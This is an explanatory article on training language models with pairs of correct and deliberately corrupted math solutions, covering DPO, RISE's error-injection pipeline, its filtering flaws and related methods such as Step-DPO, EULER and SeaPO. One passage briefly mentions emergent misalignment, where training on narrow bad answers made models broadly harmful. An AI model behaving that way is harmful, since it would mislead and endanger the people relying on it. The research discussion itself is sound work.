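# Training language models on their own inserted mistakes: mathematical reasoning gains, error detection and side effects

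## Learning from pairs of right and wrong solutions

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Such models solve many mathematical problems but also make mistakes that a careful schoolchild would avoid. One family of training methods tries to reduce these mistakes with pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Training adjusts the model so that the right solution becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. Researchers can collect wrong solutions from the model's ordinary attempts, or they can have the model insert a small mistake into one of its own correct solutions. An advantage of inserting the mistake is that the step containing it is known from the start.

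### One problem, solved twice

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give a problem that runs roughly as follows. Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, two dozen to a batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? A correct solution takes three steps:

1. Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
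2. A dozen is 12, so Beth has 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies.

Here is the same solution with a wrong number in step 2:

1. Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. A dozen is 12, so Beth has 8 × 12 = 80 cookies.
3. Each person gets 80 ÷ 16 = 5 cookies.

Step 3 divides correctly, but it starts from the wrong total, and so the answer is wrong too.

If the model wrote 80 while trying to solve the problem, the mistake is a natural error. If it wrote 96, and a prompt or a rule then changed it to 80, the mistake is an injected error. The two texts may be identical, but a natural error is one the model does make when it attempts the problem, whereas an injected error may be one it would almost never write unasked.

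Models do better when they write out steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights) to give the final answer directly, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. However, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, that written steps can contain inconsistencies, or justifications that the model produces after the fact.

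The easiest way to judge a solution is final-answer grading, in which a program compares the last number with an answer key and ignores everything before it. This method marks the second solution above as wrong without locating the error. It would also accept a solution containing 8 × 12 = 80 and then 80 ÷ 16 = 6, because the two mistakes cancel. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge such false positives in their training data.

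The cookie problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, the other standard test in this literature. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with worked solutions and final answers in a fixed format that a program can check. Both tests were hard for models in 2021. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3, then a leading model, initially scored around 15% on GSM8K. The models Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

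GSM8K and MATH are now old, easy tests for leading models. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that it took roughly three years for a model to pass 90% on GSM8K, and that a model got an almost perfect score on MATH in December 2024. Vals AI no longer runs new models on its *MATH 500* (2026), a 500-problem sample of MATH, where the best score was 96.4% in January 2026. The quality of GSM8K's questions is also in some dispute. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of them invalid. The two figures can hardly count the same defect, since models now match the answer key on more than 90% of the problems.

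### The DPO loss

Training on pairs requires a rule for updating the model's weights from each pair. The usual rule is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Previously, developers trained a separate reward model to score answers as human judges would, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO pursues the same objective without the separate reward model.

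The shortcut rests on some algebra. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model. The model that best trades reward against the penalty for drifting gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right).$$

One can solve this for the reward. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the problem. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term for the problem cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

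$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, and the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training set. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes exactly the answer $y$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model. The log ratio $h(y)$ is positive if the policy gives $y$ more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model. When $\beta$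 is large, a small shift away from the reference model is enough to lower the loss.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.4 and training doubles the probability of the chosen solution while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.45. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen solution dropped to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Researchers call such a drop in the chosen solution's probability likelihood displacement.

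A gradient step is one small change to all the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. In DPO, each pair pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight on this push is large when the policy, compared with the reference model, favours the rejected answer, and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen one. In the example above, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.36, before multiplication by $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

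The loss includes only the probabilities of the two answers in the pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes the limit on drift as implicit, entering only through the reference model. Researchers therefore have to measure how training affects the model's answers on other subjects.

### Whole solutions and single steps

Rafailov and colleagues designed their method for human preferences, such as those between summaries or dialogue responses. In mathematics, an answer key can replace the human judge. The model attempts a problem several times, and the researcher forms a full-solution pair from one attempt with the right final answer and one with a wrong one.

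Training on pairs of full solutions can penalize correct work, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. If both solutions share their first step word for word, its log ratio appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels, so the step is not penalized. But separate attempts tend to differ in wording from the first line, and training may then make a correct first step less likely because the solution went wrong later. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives this problem as the motive for an earlier method, Step-DPO, which compares only the first incorrect step with a correct version of it.

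The result is a step-level pair, which consists of two versions of one step that follow the same earlier steps. In the cookie problem, the two versions would share the question and step 1. The chosen text would be "8 × 12 = 96" and the rejected text would be "8 × 12 = 80". The loss keeps its form, but each probability is now that of the step given the problem and the steps before it. The loss therefore no longer penalizes step 3 of the wrong solution, where the division itself was correct.

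To build step-level pairs, somebody has to find or make the wrong step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that search over many possible continuations and others in which a stronger model judges the steps. Inserting an error makes the search unnecessary because the error's position is known in advance. *GPO* (2025) proves a result about step-level DPO, but the proof assumes that both versions of the step are ordinary samples from the reference model, continuing the same earlier steps. A step that the model wrote because a prompt told it to make a mistake does not meet that condition. Training on such steps may still work, but this proof does not cover it.

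### Four places for wrong text

Researchers can do more with a wrong solution than reject it. Rafailov and colleagues say that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them itself. A wrong solution can be used in four places in training, and each teaches the model something different.

In DPO, the wrong solution is the rejected answer. Training lowers the probability of "8 × 12 = 80" relative to "8 × 12 = 96" at the same point in the solution. The loss does not require the model to state that a line is wrong, so higher accuracy after such training is not by itself evidence that the model has become better at recognizing errors.

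A researcher can also show the wrong text as context. The training example might contain the question, step 1 and the faulty step 2, followed by a sentence pointing out that 8 × 12 is 96. If the loss covers only that last sentence, the model is trained to write a correction after a mistake, but is not directly trained to make or avoid the mistake itself. Cobbe and colleagues computed the loss in their fine-tuning over all the training tokens, which was reasonable with correct solutions. In the example above, the same setting would also train the model to write the faulty step.

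Wrong solutions can also help train a model to check answers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem and selected the highest-scoring one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, although the model that wrote the solutions was no better at arithmetic than before.

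Finally, the wrong solution can be the training target. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce given answers token by token, so if an answer contains 80, training makes 80 more probable. DPO does the reverse with the same text. Training on wrong solutions may also affect behaviour well beyond arithmetic, since in some experiments training on narrow sets of bad answers has produced broadly harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

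### RISE

The best-known method of training on inserted mistakes uses them as rejected answers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, call it RISE, for error-injected self-editing. RISE prompts a model to rewrite its own correct steps so that they contain a slip, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term, but remain otherwise sensible. It then trains the model with DPO on those step-level pairs together with full-solution pairs from its ordinary attempts. The model's weights do not change while it writes the faulty steps. Xu and colleagues focused on slips because they found them to be common. Qwen2-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 85.4% of GSM8K and 52.2% of MATH right before this training, and they attribute about 75% of its errors on MATH to slips. They argue that earlier work on step-level pairs had concentrated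 on steps that do not follow from the ones before. The 75% figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o classified the errors; the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 46. The share on MATH was also lower for other models, about 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Ministral-8B.

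## Editing a correct solution to insert an error

For RISE, Xu and colleagues took 8,888 problems that the Step-DPO researchers had collected with worked solutions, and discarded the solutions but kept the final answers. A little over half of the problems come from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems. Most of the others come from GSM8K or from MetaMath, which includes reworded GSM8K and MATH problems. The model being trained then writes all the solutions itself, both right and wrong.

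### From problems to pairs

The construction has five stages:

1. The model attempts each problem five times. Every attempt begins with the same prefix, "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", so that the model numbers its steps and a program can tell where each one ends.
2. The program compares the final answers with the key and picks one right attempt and one wrong attempt at random. Together they form the full-solution pair. A problem that the model gets right every time, or wrong every time, drops out here.
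3. The same model edits the right attempt one step at a time. For each step, the program picks an error type at random and gives the model the problem, the earlier steps, the step itself and an instruction to insert that error.
4. The program discards every edited step that differs too much from the original.
5. From the edited steps that remain, the program picks one at random for each problem if the model belongs to the Qwen2 series, or three if it belongs to the Llama-3.1 series. Each makes a step-level pair with its original.

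Many problems drop out at stage 2. When Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Ministral-8B, five attempts per problem left 3,872 problems and 7,743 pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, which already got 74.4% of MATH right, left only 2,748 problems after ten attempts per problem. Sampling more attempts keeps more problems because rare successes and failures are more likely to appear. Xu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the trained models got worse. They suspect that the model nearly always gets the additional problems right or nearly always gets them wrong, and that training on such problems is useless or even harmful.

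Stage 4 uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. RISE keeps a pair only if the distance is below a threshold, $\alpha$, of 0.05. A raw count of changes would be below 0.05 only if the two texts were identical, so Xu and colleagues must divide the count by something. They do not say what, but the length of the step is the natural choice. If that is what they use, an edit must change fewer than one character in twenty.

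Xu and colleagues have the model edit its own work because, they argue, it can better identify the tokens where errors are likely and matter most. This is plausible, but none of their ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) tests a different model as the editor.

### Five kinds of slip

Xu and colleagues drew their error types from solutions written by the models in their experiments. They use a separate prompt for each type to have the model replace something in the step, swap two terms or delete one. The last column below shows how common each type was among Llama-3.1-8B's natural errors on MATH, as classified by GPT-4o.

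| Error type | Operation | Instruction to the model | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Replace | Change a number, or several related numbers | 33.5% |
| Numeric or symbolic substitution | Replace | Put in a wrong value or symbol | 28.0% |
| Omission of terms | Delete | Remove a term from the calculation | 6.5% |
| Calculation order | Swap | Exchange two terms | 1.4% |
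| Calculation symbols | Replace | Change an operator such as + or − | 1.5% |

The rest of Llama's errors fall outside the five types. If the program picks each type equally often, the mix of injected errors is quite unlike the mix of natural ones, because two-fifths of the edits swap terms or change operators, while those types make up only 3% of the model's natural errors.

Four of the five prompts end with the sentence "Do not state that errors have been made." The prompt for calculation symbols, as printed, lacks it. Without this instruction, a model may add a remark that the number is wrong, and training could then teach it to avoid the remark instead of the wrong number. In *LEMMA* (2025), a separate teacher model writes whole flawed solutions. Its prompt has a similar rule and also forbids the teacher from correcting the error in later steps, because the solution must end in a wrong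 answer. RISE does not need the second rule because the model rewrites only one step.

### A worked example

In an invented problem, a café buys 6 crates of 35 oranges and 3 bags of 20. It throws away 18 spoiled oranges and squeezes 4 into each glass of juice. How many glasses can it fill?

Suppose that three of the model's five attempts reach the right answer, 63. The program picks this one:

1. The crates hold 6 × 35 = 210 oranges.
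2. The bags hold 3 × 20 = 60 oranges, so the café starts with 210 + 60 = 270 oranges altogether.
3. The café throws 18 of them away, which leaves 270 − 18 = 252 oranges.
4. Each glass takes 4 oranges, so the café can fill 252 ÷ 4 = 63 glasses.

From the two wrong attempts, it picks one that leaves out the bags:

1. The crates hold 6 × 35 = 210 oranges.
2. The café throws 18 of them away, which leaves 210 − 18 = 192 oranges.
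3. Each glass takes 4 oranges, so the café can fill 192 ÷ 4 = 48 glasses.

These two solutions make up the full-solution pair.

The model now edits the four correct steps. If the program draws a calculation error for step 1, a swap for step 2, a wrong symbol for step 3 and an omission for step 4, the edits might give the pairs below. The distance here is the number of characters changed divided by the number in the original step.

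| Text before the step | Chosen step | Rejected step | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The crates hold 6 × 35 = 210 oranges. | The crates hold 6 × 35 = 220 oranges. | 1/37 = 0.027 |
| Problem, step 1 | The bags hold 3 × 20 = 60 oranges, so the café starts with 210 + 60 = 270 oranges altogether. | The bags hold 3 × 20 = 60 oranges, so the café starts with 60 + 210 = 270 oranges altogether. | 4/93 = 0.043 |
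| Problem, steps 1–2 | The café throws 18 of them away, which leaves 270 − 18 = 252 oranges. | The café throws 18 of them away, which leaves 270 + 18 = 288 oranges. | 3/69 = 0.043 |
| Problem, steps 1–3 | Each glass takes 4 oranges, so the café can fill 252 ÷ 4 = 63 glasses. | Each glass takes 4 oranges, so the café can fill 252 glasses. | 9/70 = 0.129 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the program discards the edit to step 4 and keeps the other three. For Llama-3.1, the program would add all three to the full-solution pair, making four training pairs from this problem. For Qwen2, it would pick one of the three at random.

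The edit to step 2 passes the filter but contains no error, since 60 + 210 is also 270. Training on this pair would make a correct step less probable relative to an equally correct one, and for Qwen2 the pair has a one-in-three chance of being the only step-level pair from the problem. The edit that the program discarded was a real mistake, because 252 oranges cannot fill 252 glasses if each glass takes 4 oranges. The filter measures how much of the text has changed, which is a poor guide to whether the step is now wrong.

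### Edits that leave the step correct

RISE does not otherwise check the edits. Xu and colleagues reason that changing any number or symbol makes a correct solution wrong, so even a small model will "almost certainly" insert an error when prompted to. They do not report how often the edits introduced an error.

An edit can also leave a step correct by swapping the two factors of a product or replacing a fraction with an equal decimal. Some steps contain no calculation. If a solution opens with "Let x be the number of tickets", changing x to y does not introduce a mistake, because the rejected text ends there, before any step that uses x. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some samples have no numbers or operators and so cannot take a calculation error, but they do not say what the model writes when the program prompts it for one anyway.

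Swaps alone probably spoil well under a fifth of the step-level pairs. Only one prompt in five includes an instruction to swap, and a swap in a subtraction or division does produce an error. The prompt also requires a wrong calculation, so a competent model should pick a subtraction or division, or change the result as well. This is a guess, and checking a few hundred pairs by hand would give a better estimate.

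Wrong labels do more harm in some datasets than in others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses to tell apart statements that do and do not express a given trait. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the training examples. As more answers were swapped, accuracy held up longer for a trait whose two groups of statements were far apart in the model's internal representations than for one whose groups were close together. Their theory predicts the same pattern. When the groups are less separated, the number of examples needed to withstand a share $\epsilon$ of reversed labels grows at least roughly as fast as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. Compared with having no reversed labels, that is about 1.6 times as many examples when 10% are reversed and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

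The two sides of a RISE pair differ by a few characters, but they only loosely resemble the less separated case, because Im and Li measured the separation between groups of prompts, not between the two answers in a pair. Their bad labels also reward the wrong answer, whereas a pair such as 210 + 60 against 60 + 210 only rewards one order of the terms over the other. I expect such pairs to waste training more than they teach the model errors.

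### False steps behind right answers

The chosen side can also be wrong. RISE treats every step of a solution with the right final answer as correct, on the grounds that most such steps are. Xu and colleagues print a solution by their trained Qwen2-7B that suggests how a false step can be treated as correct. The problem asks for the maximum of 4(x + 7)(2 − x), which is 81. The last calculation is −25 + 50 + 56 = −81, and the next sentence gives the answer as 81. Unless the minus sign before 81 is a misprint, this solution has a false step and would still match the answer key. If a model had to insert an error into that line and changed −81 to 81, the rejected step would be the correct one, and training would push the model towards the mistake.

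Some evidence on how often right answers conceal false steps comes from other models and other problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by three leading models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Physicists and AI reviewers, working separately, often disagreed on the labels, and the lead author decided 16 of the 24 cases. In mathematics, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 solutions with right answers (6.6%) scored 3 or less on a measure of the reasoning process, which it interprets as a sign of lucky guesses. A lower share than in the physics study is to be expected, because a single slip in an otherwise sound solution may not lower the score that far.

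Neither percentage carries over to Qwen2-7B, a much weaker model working on much easier problems. AQuA's test questions are multiple-choice, and if the AQuA questions in RISE's training data also list the options, a flawed solution can reach the right letter by luck, which may make the problem worse. However, if one step out of six is false and the program picks one step at random, the false step has only a one-in-six chance of entering a step-level pair. The full-solution pair always includes the false step, but so would ordinary DPO on full solutions.

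### What an automatic check would catch

A calculator would remove some of these bad labels. On the chosen side, it would flag −25 + 50 + 56 = −81. On the rejected side, a rule could require every edited step to contain a false equation. In the café example, that rule would correctly keep 6 × 35 = 220 and throw out 60 + 210 = 270. But it would also throw out 270 + 18 = 288, which is correct arithmetic. That step is wrong because the oranges in the story are thrown away, which leaves fewer of them, and a calculator can't tell that from the equation. The edit to step 4 leaves no equation to check.

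Comparing the edited calculation with the original would be better. This would distinguish an edit that changes the value, such as 270 + 18 to 270 − 18, from one that only reorders the terms, such as 60 + 210 to 210 + 60. A computer algebra program can extend the comparison to expressions with variables. It would discard a pair such as (2 − x)(x + 7) and (x + 7)(2 − x), which are equal for every x. But a different value does not prove a mistake. If the model changes "2 hours" to "120 minutes", the number changes but the step is still right. The comparison also cannot help when the original step is wrong.

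Such programs mostly cannot detect faults in the reasoning itself. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human annotators looked for solutions that reached the right answer by skipping essential steps or by misreading a theorem, a concept or the problem. Every equation in such a solution can be true. But the annotators were allowed to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, so their review could miss some errors that a calculator finds easily.

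Another option is to ask for an error that a program can confirm. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) prompts the model to insert exactly one subtle error that changes the final answer, and to return the new answer separately. A program can then compare that answer with the correct one and reject a harmless edit, such as swapping the terms of a sum. RISE's edits can't be checked this way because the model rewrites one step and stops. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserts the error with a program instead of a language model. The program replaces one number in the middle of a solution with a similar one, for instance by transposing two digits, so the new number always differs from the old one.

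### Whether the type of error matters

Xu and colleagues say an advantage of injecting errors is that researchers can aim the training at particular mistakes. To test their design, they retrained Qwen2-7B with different edited pairs. The first row below is the standard version, and each other row changes one thing.

| Edited pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: five typed prompts, random mixture, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 88.4 | 59.9 |
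| $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 88.5 | 59.3 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 87.9 | 59.6 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 87.7 | 59.3 |
| Mostly calculation errors | 88.2 | 59.0 |
| Mostly substitution errors | 88.1 | 58.6 |
| Mostly omissions | 87.8 | 58.7 |
| Typed prompts written by a language model | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| Generic prompt to introduce an error | 88.3 | 59.7 |

Most of the differences are tiny. On GSM8K, 0.1 points is one or two problems out of 1,319, and on MATH, 0.2 points is ten problems out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs, so a gap of a few tenths could easily be due to chance.

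The threshold of 0.05 gave the best result on MATH, while 0.01 was slightly better on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K falls steadily as the threshold rises, which fits the idea that models learn more from closer pairs, but the total drop is 0.8 points. The result at 0.01 is a little odd if the distance is a share of characters. A one-digit change would then pass the filter only if the step had more than 100 characters, and all the edits in the café example would fail. Either the models' steps were long or the measure works differently.

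Xu and colleagues also varied the number of edited pairs per problem, from one to all that passed the filter. Qwen2-7B got worse on both tests as the number rose, and Llama-3.1-8B did best with three. Xu and colleagues point out that Llama's solutions are about three steps longer than Qwen's, so there is more to edit. Each problem still contributes only one full-solution pair, so adding edited pairs also changes the balance of the training set, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of having more edited pairs.

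The choice of mixture made more difference. When one type of error dominated, accuracy on MATH was 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than with the random mixture. That is a large share of the 1.8 points that Xu and colleagues report gaining from adding the edited pairs to full-solution pairs. The random mixture beat even the set with mostly calculation errors, although about 60% of Qwen2-7B's natural errors on MATH were miscalculations. This suggests that it is not best to train mostly on the mistakes a model makes most often, and Xu and colleagues conclude that variety helps.

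The result from the generic prompt fits least well with the idea that targeting specific error types matters. The prompt reads "Edit the current step to introduce an error", followed by the usual instruction not to mention the error, and names no error type. The model trained on these edits scored within 0.2 points of the standard version on both tests. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it means that RISE does not depend on careful prompt writing and can cover errors that nobody has listed. They used the same generic prompt to extend the method to programming problems. But this result also means that a researcher would have got practically the same accuracy without drawing up the five error types.

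Targeting error types could still matter if the generic prompt produced much the same errors as the type-specific prompts. A model asked to insert an error into a line of arithmetic will probably change a number, and the filter then removes more elaborate edits. Xu and colleagues do not classify the errors that the generic prompt produced, so this remains a guess. A direct test would train one model mostly on omissions and another mostly on miscalculations, then count both kinds of error in each model's new solutions. The mixture experiment came close to this design, but its results include only overall accuracy. The ablations support the narrower claim that pairing a correct step with a slightly altered copy helps, but they give little reason to think that researchers must choose the alterations by type.

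### Announced and implausible mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found it harder to get usable errors from a prompt. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they wanted realistic mistakes for training models to correct themselves. In early experiments, the models they prompted often acknowledged the mistake in the text or made one that looked unnatural, so they used a program to generate errors by rule for the main experiments. They mention the failed prompts only in their discussion and do not give the prompts, the failure rate or the names of the models, so their experience can't be compared directly with the "almost certainly" of Xu and colleagues.

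The two accounts may well be compatible. Announcing an error adds text, and RISE's filter removes edits that add much text. If the model appended "(this is wrong)" to step 2 of the café solution, that alone would change 16 characters out of 93, a distance of 0.17. Implausible errors pass the filter more easily, since 6 × 35 = 910 is as close to the original as 6 × 35 = 220. Such errors probably made RISE's training less efficient, because a model that would never write 910 gains little from learning to avoid it. Implausible errors were a more serious problem for Wu and colleagues, who needed errors that resembled the model's own. They think careful examples in the prompt might help, but add that refining such examples starts to look a lot like writing a rule-based error generator.

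## Other ways to obtain wrong solutions, and how wrong they should be

RISE needs only a prompt to produce its errors, but they may not be errors the model would make on its own. Other researchers look for the step that went wrong in the model's failed attempts, or train a separate model to write wrong solutions. Most of these methods take more work than prompting, and they produce different kinds of error. The researchers also disagree about how wrong a rejected solution should be.

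### Finding the error in a failed attempt

A researcher can collect natural errors with only an answer key and enough samples. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur et al., 2024) reports an eightfold gain in efficiency from training on incorrect model-written solutions. However, models make fewer errors as they improve, which is why RISE had so few usable problems with Qwen2.5-7B.

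A failed attempt also isn't labeled with the step where it went wrong. Step-DPO, which Lai, Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on a stronger model to find the first wrong step. The errors are natural, but the researcher has to pay for the stronger model, and any step it misjudges becomes a bad label.

Repeated sampling can replace the judge. Suppose a researcher stops a solution to the café problem after step 1 and lets the model finish it ten times, then does the same after step 2. If two of the ten continuations from step 1 end in a wrong answer, but seven of the ten from step 2 do, step 2 is probably the cause. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) calls a step unreliable whenever the error rate rises in this way. The rule is noisy with small samples. If a harmless step leaves the true error rate at 20%, comparing ten continuations from before the step with ten from after it will show a rise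 about 39% of the time.

A step's advantage, $A$, is how much it changes the expected result. *GPO* proves that step-level DPO, with preferences set by the advantage, has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$. A correct step can therefore deserve rejection if the model tends to go wrong after it.

Later methods use more than the first wrong step. *Full-Step-DPO* trains a reward model to score every step and uses all the scores in the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also lists Step-KTO and CausalFlow. Step-KTO combines feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer. CausalFlow intervenes on individual steps to find the ones that cause a failure, then pairs each with a validated correction.

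MDPO trains on pairs of three sizes. Some are ordinary full-solution pairs, and others contrast an unreliable step with a continuation that reached the right answer. For the rest, GPT-4 finds the first miscalculated step in an attempt, corrects it and finishes the solution, and Lin keeps the pair if the final answer is right. This reverses RISE's edit, since the error is natural and the correct step is the artificial one. The loss also differs from DPO. It has no reference model, and scores each text by its average log-probability per token,

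$$s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{earlier steps}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Training then minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \gamma\big)$, so the chosen text has to lead by a margin, $\gamma$.

Lin built 30,000 pairs and trained Qwen2-7B on them, which raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 83.4% on GSM8K and from 54.2% to 56.5% on MATH. In Lin's own runs, Step-DPO reached 82.1% and 55.1%. Lin's method differs from Step-DPO in both loss and data, but a similar loss without the finer pairs reached only 54.9% on MATH, so the pairs probably account for most of the difference. Training on the calculation pairs alone raised accuracy to 55.9% on MATH and from 42.1% to 45.5% on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more awkward numbers. These results support Xu and colleagues' view that slips are worth training on, although Lin reports a single score for each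 setting.

### Going wrong from a chosen step

*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) chooses in advance where the two solutions diverge, so it does not have to search for the error. It keeps the first $k$ steps of a correct solution, pairs the correct ending with an incorrect one, and computes the loss only on the steps after $k$. It mixes these pairs with ordinary full-solution pairs, which are meant to keep the solutions well-formed overall.

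In the café problem, with $k = 2$, both versions would start from 270 oranges. The correct ending subtracts the 18 spoiled ones and arrives at 63 glasses. A wrong ending might add them, giving 270 + 18 = 288 and then 288 ÷ 4 = 72 glasses. The loss penalizes both steps, although the division is correct. In a longer ending, it might also penalize several correct steps before the mistake. The method therefore locates errors less precisely than Step-DPO or RISE, but it produces errors that develop over several steps, which editing one step cannot do.

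### A model trained to prefer wrong solutions

*EULER* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces wrong solutions by running DPO with the labels reversed. It samples solutions, sorts them by whether the final answer is correct, and trains a copy of the model with the wrong ones as the chosen answers and the right ones as the rejected answers. When given an ordinary instruction to solve a problem step by step, the copy tends to get it wrong. Training a model to prefer wrong answers also carries risks.

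The model trained on reversed labels makes errors that look more natural than those from a prompt. In one problem, Paul has $15 and buys bread for $2, butter for $3 and juice for twice the price of the bread. When a prompt asked for an incorrect solution, the model wrote the correct working under the label "Correct solution" and then added a false final answer under the label "Incorrect final answer". The model trained on reversed labels took the whole bill of $9 to be the price of the juice, added the bread and butter again, and left Paul with $1 instead of $6. Untrained models also gave the reversed-label model's solutions a higher probability on average, which suggests these solutions are closer to what they would write themselves.

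EULER puts three of these wrong solutions into the prompt with a warning to avoid them, instead of using them as rejected answers. SFT then trains the model to reproduce a correct solution by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The three wrong solutions are also in the prompt at test time. The abstract claims an improvement of more than 4% over all the baselines. Averaged over five tests, the lead over the best baseline is 2.5 points for Llama3-8B and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the Llama3-8B lead exceeds 4%, and only as a proportion of the baseline's score.

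The gain also depends on having the errors in the prompt. Without them, Llama3-8B scored 61.2% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1%, nearly the same as after plain SFT on the larger model's solutions (61.3% and 76.0%). EULER's training therefore teaches a model to use the errors as warnings, which requires running the error model on every new question. The untrained models scored 57.8% and 66.3%, so the training does help without errors in the prompt, but no more than plain SFT does.

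### SeaPO and training without pairs

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, have the model insert errors by prompt, as RISE does, but in whole answers and with no limit on how much may change. Their material is UltraFeedback, a general collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models. The usual practice is to treat one good answer as chosen and pick one of the other three at random as rejected. Rao and colleagues object that the rejected answer may then be just as good. They instead prompt the model to rewrite the good answer with one of three kinds of error, in equal shares:

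- A correctness error is a wrong fact or calculation.
- A logic error is a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion.
- A hallucination is an invention. In an answer about the atomic theory of Descartes' age, for example, the model replaced the atoms with tiny invisible fairies.

Rao and colleagues then train with KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization. DPO needs two answers to the same problem, whereas KTO takes one answer at a time, with a label that says whether it is acceptable. It uses the same log ratio, $h(y)$, but compares it with a reference point, $z_0$, instead of with a partner's log ratio. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and feel losses more strongly. Rao and colleagues write the value of an outcome $z$ as

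$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -\lambda\,(z_0 - z)^{a} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

An exponent $a$ below 1 makes each further gain count for less, and a $\lambda$ above 1 makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. Training increases the value of an acceptable answer by raising $h(y)$, but for an unacceptable answer the comparison must be reversed so that a fall in $h(y)$ counts as a gain. The loss function printed by Rao and colleagues omits this reversal. Taken literally, it would make unacceptable answers more probable too, so the omission is presumably a simplification.

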